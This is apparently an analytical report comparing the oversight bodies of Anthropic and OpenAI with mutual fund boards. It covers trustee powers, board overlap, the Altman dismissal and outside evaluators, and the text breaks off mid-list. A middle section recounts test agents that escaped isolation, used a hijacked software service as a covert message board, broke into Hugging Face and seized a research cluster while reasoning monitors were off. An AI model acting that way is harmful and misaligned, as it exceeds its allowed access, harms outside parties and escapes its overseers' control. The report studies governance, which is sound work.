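The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have a contractual right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust. This account comes from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

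This resembles a fund adviser's duty to provide what directors reasonably need for the yearly review. The right to resources may go further, if it lets the trustees hire their own experts. But the exception for expense could be important. Suppose the trustees ask for a new test that would take two months and a lot of computing power. Anthropic's staff would know the cost much better than the trustees would, and nobody would know the benefit until the test was done. The exception applies only if the expense is clearly unreasonable, which favors the trustees in a close case, but they may have to argue about the value of a test that the company knows more about.

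Such a right also takes time to enforce, as the Navellier trustees found even though a federal statute supported them. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger practical remedy, because they can remove a majority of the directors if the company won't answer. But removing directors over one withheld document would be extreme.

#### The company's safety policy

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees receive some information without having to ask for it. In the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to deploy a model that might have reached a new level of risk. Before going ahead, they had to give the board and the trust their decision, the report behind it and any feedback. The trustees would see the evidence in time to object, but the policy did not require their consent.

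By mid-2026 the trust could also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular safety briefings. The power to approve reviewers partly addresses the problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors, whom the factories chose themselves. But this power is weaker than the random assignment that Duflo and colleagues tested, because Anthropic can decide which names to propose. Trustees who know few people in the field may accept a qualified reviewer without knowing that the company passed over a more skeptical one.

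The directors are closer to the evidence than the trustees are. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell in October 2026, according to KSL. Both owe their seats to the trust, so the trustees may have a source of information besides management. But the directors also depend on staff for technical facts. A report that passes from an engineer to an executive, then to a director and then to a trustee can lose a lot of detail, even if everyone is honest.

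### Who chooses and pays the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, trustees have chosen their own successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Mutual funds use a very similar process.

Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as a way for trustees to reevaluate one another frequently, and it does make it easy to replace someone who isn't doing the work. But a trustee who disagrees with the others needs their votes within a year to stay. A longer term would better protect both lone critics and trustees who neglect their work.

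Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from the original five trustees. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. In late October 2026, one seat was empty and the other three trustees were former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

The seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, who left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). If trustees can expect good jobs at Anthropic afterward, they have a reason to stay on friendly terms with its managers, even if they own none of its stock. Cuéllar's move alone doesn't show that he went easy on the company as a trustee. A waiting period of a few years between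 the two roles would reduce the incentive to do so.

The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. The original group included Paul Christiano, who founded an organization that researches how to make AI systems safe. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in that field. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. Stubbs has run large scientific projects and advised the government on defense technology, and may be able to judge evidence about a new model well. However, specialists are more likely to know which tests a company should have run and didn't mention, and an overseer that relies on the company for information is weakest at noticing such omissions.

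#### Money

The trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested", and they would gain nothing from the trust's share even if Anthropic's value doubled. They are therefore less tied to the company's profits than well-paid fund directors are to the adviser's. But they could still be paid for overseeing the company, and neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' account mentions what they earn or who sets the amount. The level of pay alone wouldn't settle how independent they are, because the same sum might matter little to Bernanke and a great deal to someone else.

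In its announcement, Anthropic observed that corporations often pay directors in shares, which encourages them to care about stockholders' financial interests. If Anthropic does this too, the directors the trust elects, who can stop a release, would gain from the company's commercial success, while the trustees would not.

### Who can overrule or change the trust

The strongest early criticism of the trust came in 2024, when AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The company therefore hadn't shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

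Anthropic had acknowledged the existence of such a power. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the trust:

- The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and directors can agree on one, but only until the trust gains the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees.

The time limit on agreement with the directors is sensible, since directors chosen by the trustees would be a poor check on changes the trustees wanted. The stockholders' power is the most controversial. Anthropic calls it a "failsafe" for an experimental arrangement and says the required supermajority grows as the trust gains power. Stockholders could use it to remove the trustees' powers if the trustees turned out to be incompetent or tried to wreck the company. But the trust is most useful when it can resist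 people who would profit from ignoring safety, and these are often the same people who could vote to weaken it.

The size of the supermajority therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the founders' 50.1% counts toward it. If it does count and the threshold is two-thirds, the other shareholders couldn't change the trust without the founders, but the founders would need only another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the remaining votes. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes. The founders' share could protect the trust from outside investors while making it more dependent on the founders.

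In October 2026 loops resolved some of the early uncertainty, finding nothing in Anthropic's charter that would let other shareholders override the trust. The trust's Class T stock could be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A separate private voting agreement might also limit the trustees' choice of directors.

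Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements as exhibits to the S-1 on October 26, according to Rijo. The filing answers part of the 2024 complaint, which was largely about secrecy. Investors and the public can also now check the terms of the trust without relying on the company's summary, though publishing the terms doesn't strengthen them.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also argues that it's risky to assume that power inside an AI company matches what is on paper, a problem no document can resolve. OpenAI's directors used their formal authority to fire its chief executive in 2023, but he was back within days. If Anthropic's trustees elected directors who wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei, those directors could have the full legal right to do so and still face resistance from the founders, employees, customers and investors.

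#### The case for this design

Anthropic argues that a dangerous AI system could harm people who, unlike customers and suppliers, may never have dealt with the company and had no chance to negotiate with it. Ordinary corporate law gives only stockholders the right to elect, remove and sue directors. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider other people's interests, but they still have to please stockholders to keep their seats. The trust is meant to change this by making a majority of the directors answerable to someone other than stockholders.

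This is a good reason to have an overseer with no financial stake, and also a reason to keep the overseer out of routine business, where Anthropic thinks safety and commercial success usually support each other. The company expects the trust to focus mainly on extreme risks, for example by making sure managers have reasons to evaluate models carefully instead of rushing to release them first. Trustees who had to approve every product would need a large staff, and might become too involved in the work to question it, as happened to some British fund directors.

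The requirement to consult Anthropic may also have an advantage. As in Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, trustees who work closely with the company may hear early doubts that nobody would share with a hostile overseer. However, the trustees both advise and monitor the company, and in that model this combination can discourage a CEO from sharing information.

If the founders worry more about safety than outside investors do, their votes protect the company from pressure to cut corners, since investors might otherwise elect three directors who care mostly about profits. But the trust would then matter most when the founders themselves were wrong, and that is when they could use their votes against it.

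Once the founders' share disappears, the trust will have more influence. The board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over all at once.

### OpenAI's committee and its two boards

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, so when it restructured its commercial business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The resulting commitments cover the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and its safety committee.

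The committee reviews how the company develops and releases its models, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk limits. The company's staff write those limits, so a committee that could only check whether staff had followed them would have to accept a badly chosen limit.

OpenAI's directors also have a clearer instruction than Anthropic's. On questions of safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance several interests. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a director can usually argue that staying ahead of less careful competitors also serves the mission.

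#### Who decides on a release

The chief executive normally makes the first decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of safety staff made recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he appointed decided whether to release a model and accept any remaining risk. The committee could review these decisions and require reports, and the board could reverse them.

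The committee can therefore choose how closely to look. A committee that reads every safety report in detail could catch a problem before release, but one that waits for staff to raise concerns will mostly see the problems staff already think are serious. Both have the same power to halt a release, but its usefulness depends on whether the committee gets the evidence early enough and has people who can spot what is missing.

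The agreements help the committee get information in two ways. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The company must also supply the Foundation with staff and resources. A committee with access to engineers can ask for new analysis instead of relying on a finished presentation. But if those engineers expect to return to their usual jobs, they may hesitate to embarrass their managers. Fund compliance officers who work for the adviser are in a similar position.

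#### The same people on both boards

When the structure began, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the main exception. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not be on the company's board. An eight-member Foundation board could meet this requirement with six members still on both boards.

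This overlap makes the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors less useful. Suppose Kolter and one other outsider wanted to replace the company's board after it ignored a safety warning. They would have to persuade several of the people they wanted to remove. Using the committee's power to halt a release would be easier, but three of its four members were also company directors in October 2025, so Kolter could lose a vote there too.

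The overlap does make it easier for information to reach the overseer. A Foundation director who attends the company's board meetings hears its plans there, so the company can't easily hide a major product from that director. The three committee members who served on both boards were also outsiders, not OpenAI managers, so they weren't employees judging their own work. But they shared responsibility for the company's strategy and may have found it awkward to stop a release they had supported as directors.

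Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation also has a financial stake in the company it oversees. After the restructuring, it owned about 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth around $130 billion. If halting a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion that it could otherwise spend on charity. The Foundation's directors don't personally own that money, but they might still see a loss of that size as harm to its mission.

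Either attorney general could act if OpenAI broke its commitments, and OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes in governance. Morley and colleagues say that Anthropic itself and groups of its long-term stockholders can enforce its trust agreement. That helps if the trustees neglect their duties, but the company and its stockholders are unlikely to sue the trustees for being too lenient with the company. An attorney general is a more plausible defender of the public, but also depends on OpenAI, whistleblowers or reporters to learn about a problem.

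### Where the comparison with fund boards fails

The table compares the formal arrangements at a typical US mutual fund, Anthropic, and OpenAI. The OpenAI column describes the arrangements of October 2025.

| | Fund board | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can refuse | The adviser's contract | Directors, but not products | A model's release |
| What happens if it does nothing | The contract lapses | The directors keep running the company | The release goes ahead |
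| What it must be shown | What it reasonably needs to judge the contract | What it reasonably requests, with exceptions, and notice of some major actions | Safety information given to the company's directors, through its chair |
| Who chooses its members | First the adviser, then mostly the independent directors | First Anthropic, then the trustees after consulting it | The Foundation's board |
| Financial tie | Paid seats, and sometimes investments in the funds | No stake in Anthropic | The Foundation owned about 26% of the company |

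The most important difference may be what happens when the overseer does nothing. A fund's advisory contract lapses without a yearly vote, so even a passive board regularly gets a chance to ask questions. An AI company can keep releasing models while its overseer stays silent, so the overseer has to notice a problem and take the initiative, which is harder when the company controls most of the evidence.

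Anthropic's documents require a yearly vote on the trustees, not on the company. A closer equivalent of the fund review would be a rule that Anthropic's authority to deploy its most capable models expires each year unless the trustees renew it. This would give the trustees more power over the company's strategy, which the S-1 says they aren't supposed to have. They might approve the renewal every time, as fund boards do, but the company would still have to answer their questions on a fixed date each year.

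Lab overseers also get less practice. A fund director who serves 60 funds could vote on 600 contract renewals in ten years, and can learn from earlier mistakes how to recognize an evasive answer. A trustee may help choose only a few directors in that time. Even a committee that reviews every major release may learn little from one model that helps it judge the next, because the models differ so much. But the trustees watch only one company. If they give it enough time, they could know it much better than a fund director knows any one of 60 funds, although several trustees also run other organizations.

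Safety is also harder to compare than fees, even when overseers have test results from several companies. Two companies can use different tests, or run the same test with different amounts of computing power. A low score may mean that a model is safe or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Overseers need to decide before a release, so they can't wait to count the incidents that follow it.

Fund investors can look up the fee they pay, and they can leave the fund or sue. The public can't withdraw from the risks of an AI company's models in the same way. Lawsuits by fund investors have also made some fund boards' files public, but there is no similar body of evidence on the overseers of AI labs.

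The comparison works better for what happens after an overseer refuses. Like the managers who defeated the Navellier and Yacktman directors, Anthropic's founders have close personal ties to what they run, and they also hold half of the company's general votes. If the trust chose directors who wanted to replace the founders, employees' votes could decide the outcome, and many of those employees would have joined because of the founders.

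## What the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic have done in practice

The overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic have worked almost entirely in private, apart from the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. Some of the evidence about them is testimony under oath, but most of the rest is either what the companies choose to publish about themselves or inference by critics who have seen few internal records.

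### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI. Two of them, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work there. On November 17 these three and Sutskever removed Altman as chief executive. They explained publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

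Toner gave more detail in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the board was judging safety partly on inaccurate information from the person it was supposed to check. But she wasn't speaking under oath, and she had lost her board seat in the dispute.

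Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. According to OpenAI, he held the fund in his own name only temporarily and had no financial interest in it. Two directors who joined after the crisis, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, answered that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Managers may therefore not have thought the board needed to know about ChatGPT's release. An organization that decides what is important enough to report can leave its overseer uninformed without meaning to deceive.

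#### Where the directors got their evidence

More came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati had told employees in 2024 that she never approached the board about Altman, but that when directors contacted her, she answered their questions with criticisms she had already given him.

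Like the Wellington funds' boards in 1974, OpenAI's directors therefore had a split inside management and an insider willing to argue against the person in charge. But Sutskever testified that parts of the memo relied on what Murati had told him, and that he hadn't checked those parts with the other people involved. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without an outside investigation, whereas Clipper's directors hired a consulting firm before they chose a new adviser.

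#### The reversal and the review

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, the two executives who had supplied the board's evidence. The board had just made Murati interim chief executive. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

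OpenAI's directors never published their evidence against Altman, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an unexplained accusation. The Yacktman directors had a similar problem when they asked shareholders to reject a well-known manager. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. They also criticized the board for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

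Despite the first conclusion, the dismissal could still have been partly about safety, because a board with no objection to any particular product can still worry that it can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety. But the criticism of the process is persuasive. An inquiry would have tested the secondhand claims in the memo, and the board could have shown employees the findings.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman was a refusal in the strongest sense, but it did not last long enough to be much of a check. Afterward, Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and the company set up new oversight arrangements. The new directors made those decisions, though, and the old directors had wanted a different chief executive.

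### Delays that the safety committee requested

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman as one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024). In September the committee became independent, led by Zico Kolter and without Altman. OpenAI said its managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript of Kolter's May 2026 testimony in the Musk trial. Kolter said that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that many other times its requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back.

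Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that an overseer at an AI company has refused something. A delay counts as a refusal even if the model comes out later. The requests for data are also encouraging. The fund trustees in the Commonwealth case asked good questions but voted without proper answers, whereas Kolter describes a committee that made the company wait.

However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers. A two-month delay that led to better safeguards would be a substantial check, unlike a two-day delay to let directors finish reading. Kolter also had an interest in presenting his committee's work favorably, and OpenAI was defending itself against the claim that the nonprofit had lost control of the business.

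The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. It could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee's authority, or that they never lost anything they cared about. We would learn more from a case in which management objected and the committee got its way.

The two formal delays are stronger evidence of a capable committee if a captured one would rarely request a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the committee reviewed 12 models and that a capable committee delays 1 model in 10. If a captured committee delays only 1 in 100, the capable committee is about 39 times as likely to request exactly two delays. But a captured committee might also request delays that management already wanted. If that raised its rate to 1 model in 20, the capable committee would be only about 2.3 times as likely to request exactly two.

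### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but according to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code.

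The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The agents communicated by turning a service that OpenAI used for installing software into a message board. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
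| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's internal research network | On-call staff traced this to a hacking test and the message board, but advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| July 5 | Had taken over the software service and overloaded it | Staff took the service offline, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board |
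| July 7–8 | Found a new way onto the internet and built a new message board | Staff had resumed the tests after making repairs |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| July 19–20 | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

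The people leading OpenAI's response in early July didn't know what some of their colleagues had seen in May and June. If they had briefed the committee then, they could have answered every question honestly and still left out the message board. Important information seems to have stayed with a few teams, so an overseer who spoke only to executives would have missed it.

Other concerns did reach senior executives. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed them warnings months before the attack. Executives told the employees that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time. If this is accurate, the committee could have learned of the concerns from management without waiting for anyone to discover the message board.

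#### Whether anyone told the committee

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its agents or played any part in the decisions before the attack. OpenAI's public summary of the incident doesn't mention the committee. On July 24, after the attack became public, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident. The technical report adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's usual safety governance, which includes the committee.

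The public record therefore shows the committee overseeing the response to the attack, but doesn't show it overseeing the events that led up to it. If nobody told the committee about those events, it had no chance to intervene. If it knew and let the tests continue, its problem was judgment, and more information might not have helped.

The committee would have needed early notice to step in. About six weeks passed between the first sightings in late May and the decision to resume testing on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. Part-time directors could plausibly have stepped in during those six weeks, but probably not during the last four days.

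Reviewing models before release is also poorly suited to this kind of danger. The committee oversees development too, but the briefings OpenAI described in 2024 were about major releases. Nobody had to ask permission to release the main model behind the attack, so the committee might never have had its usual occasion for a detailed review.

The committee could still have found a warning sign without knowing about the message board. OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, but it hadn't turned it on for the hacking tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A director who asked for a list of the tests that ran without monitoring would have found the gap if the list was complete.

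#### What changed after the attack

OpenAI paused some training of models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended monitoring to far more of its research. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes were real and costly, but the attack itself gave managers strong reasons to make them, and OpenAI hasn't said that the committee demanded any of them.

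OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who can stop a test. This should help teams share information, but the published outline doesn't specify when staff must inform the committee.

In November 2026, California sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. It also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide full details. The state has not yet proven these allegations.

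The committee may get answers from OpenAI more easily than a state investigating the company would. But if the company did resist subpoenas, the committee shouldn't assume that OpenAI will volunteer everything. The lawsuit could eventually make some of the committee's files public, as shareholders' lawsuits have done with fund boards' files.

#### The dismissed safety staff

Employees can also inform an overseer, if they feel safe enough to speak. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that studied the incident.

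OpenAI said the three employees had mishandled sensitive information, and told Forlini it had found a pattern of violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. Korbak said a manager had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI objected to her opening an executive's email using access the company had given her for recruiting.

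Neither side has published enough to show whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since an employee can break confidentiality rules while doing useful safety work. But the former employees say colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If so, the committee has fewer chances to hear bad news before management reports it, even if the dismissals were fair.

### Who works for the committee

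In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent ten seconds on each would need over 190 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. A part-time committee can't investigate on that scale without help, so it has to rely on someone else's summary.

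The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced people to run its grant programs, finances and operations, and none of the descriptions mentioned oversight of the company.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, came close to answering this criticism when he testified in May. Asked about safety research, he said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. The Foundation doesn't need to do safety research itself, but someone has to examine the company's research on the committee's behalf.

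Although there is no public evidence that the committee has help, OpenAI may be lending it engineers under an unpublished agreement. OpenAI could resolve the question by stating how many people work for the committee, who decides their pay and promotion, and whether they can look at the company's systems without asking permission each time.

The committee could check some matters without inside information. OpenAI promised in its safety policy to review the policy at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. Not For Private Gain found that the company had designated its Astra model as having critical hacking skills while still using the version from April 2025. By then, OpenAI had promised an update and paused some of its work on Astra. The policy's date was public, so the committee didn't need management to tell it that the policy was old.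 It may have pressed for an update in private, but if so, it didn't get one until after Astra had received the critical designation.

#### Paul Christiano and the other new directors

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on making models follow human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards. The Foundation says that he will stay out of anything involving OpenAI in that job, and out of all model evaluations.

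Christiano gives the committee a specialist who may notice when a test is missing or too easy. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. If the committee's earlier members all stayed, two of its five members now sit only on the Foundation's board, and the three who sit on both boards could outvote them.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign's critical assessment of the first year after the restructuring, notes that Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for a second director who serves only the Foundation. It also suggests that the company wanted better publicity after the attack. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, Christiano could be just as useful, and his appointment would be an example of public pressure strengthening an overseer.

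The other appointments did less for the board's independence. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a bank that is a customer of OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from the Musk trial show that D'Angelo, an early member of the safety committee, personally owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, as did Altman and Brockman. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Owning the shares gives D'Angelo a financial interest in how much computing power OpenAI buys, though it doesn't show that he judged any model differently.

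#### The first annual report

OpenAI also agreed to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by September 2026, though the first wasn't due until about the end of October. It calls for the report to cover how often the committee has used its powers and how the company told the committee about safety incidents. Kolter's testimony would be much easier to assess if the report also gave the length of each delay and the changes the company made before release.

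### What Anthropic's trust has done

Nobody seems to have testified publicly about the work of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so its record consists mostly of appointments. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, who led a data software company, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan followed in 2026, although loops had to infer by elimination that Liddell holds one of the trust's seats.

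The trust has used its main power, appointing directors, four times, but that isn't enough to show that it acts as a real check. All four directors are experienced leaders whom Anthropic's founders or investors might have picked themselves. The trust has made a difference if its directors ask harder questions than the founders' or investors' picks would have, or if it turned down somebody management wanted, but the appointment announcements wouldn't reveal either.

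#### Vacancies

The board seat that was empty before Anthropic's public offering had belonged to Kreps, who resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trustees were responsible for filling it, so management isn't solely to blame for the trust's lack of a board majority in early October.

The trust was also short of trustees. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had left and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined. The trust then seems to have had three trustees out of a planned five. The number rose to four when Ben Bernanke joined in July (Anthropic, 2026), fell to three when Cuéllar left in August, and returned to four when Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

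Half of the trustees had therefore served less than four months by late October, just before the company went public. New trustees may bring a fresh view, but they need time to learn whom to ask and which earlier promises to check. Trustees who rely on the company for information will rely on it even more in their first months. With only three trustees, two make a majority, so each departure can change the trust's decisions considerably.

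#### Safety policy and disagreements

Anthropic's safety policy has let the company's board approve changes to it after consulting the trust, so the trustees could advise on a change but couldn't block it. In February 2026, Anthropic made a major change by dropping its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate. The company argued that stopping wouldn't make the world safer if less careful competitors continued.

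The trustees' advice isn't public. They may have agreed with the company's argument, which is a serious one. They may have objected without success, or persuaded Anthropic to keep parts of the policy it had meant to remove. Only the last would be a real check, and outsiders would need to see earlier drafts to know whether it happened.

No disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's management seems to have become public. When Bahl and Robinson left, both praised the company's commitment to safety in Anthropic's own announcement. Their praise may well be sincere, but a departing trustee would be unlikely to publish a complaint there. Trustees may also avoid public criticism to keep the staff's trust.

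Anthropic also had containment failures in 2026. At the end of July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Not For Private Gain considers them less serious than OpenAI's and blames an outside vendor's mistake in setting up the tests. The incidents still gave the trustees a reason to ask how the company checks its vendors and how quickly it would tell them about a similar incident. If the trustees asked, the public has no way of knowing what answers they got.

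### How private refusals would look from outside

If a committee told an AI company to hold back a model until it had better safeguards, and the company agreed, the public would see a model that came out later than expected, perhaps with more restrictions. The public would see the same thing if engineers had found a bug or the company had run short of computing power. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack are consistent with either a firm demand from its committee or a decision managers made on their own.

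Counting delays wouldn't solve this. Suppose a company plans a dozen releases, half of which would be late for ordinary reasons, and its committee delays two at random. On average, one of the two would have been late anyway, so the expected number of late releases rises only from six to seven. Chance alone would typically move the number by one or two, so an outsider couldn't detect the committee's influence.

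A private refusal by Anthropic's trust would be even less visible. If the trustees rejected a director management had suggested, the public might see a seat stay empty for several months, but that could also happen if the trustees were slow or couldn't find anyone willing to serve. The trustees could also win a change to a safety policy before anyone outside the company knew that management had wanted something else.

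Overseers could make these cases easier to tell apart by publishing a record of the company's original proposal, their own request and the final decision. Waiting some months after the decision would avoid revealing secrets while it is still open. The same kind of record would help in judging fund boards. A trust that elects directors could instead report how many candidates came from management and how many of those the trustees turned down.

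## Whether outside evaluators give lab overseers a second source of information

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside researchers work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with closer access than earlier outside testers usually had. Their findings could give overseers an account of the evidence written by someone other than management. How much this helps depends on whether the findings reach the overseers and what the company can remove from them first.

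Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and those procedures are hard to examine from outside.

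### What METR can do at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had studied the Hugging Face attack. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff do. Anthropic also gave them equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

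Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture only partly meets this standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its newest models and safeguards, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is probably big enough to manage without Anthropic's money, but it has other reasons to stay on good terms with an important supplier. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet. Duflo and colleagues tested central payment, among other changes, with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

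In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But Anthropic takes part voluntarily, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

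This criticism is strongest if people expect METR to stop Anthropic from doing something. An evaluator that only informs an overseer doesn't need authority of its own. But it depends on the company for continued access, so it has a reason not to upset managers even if they pay it nothing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, introduced four outside groups, each with a limited task:

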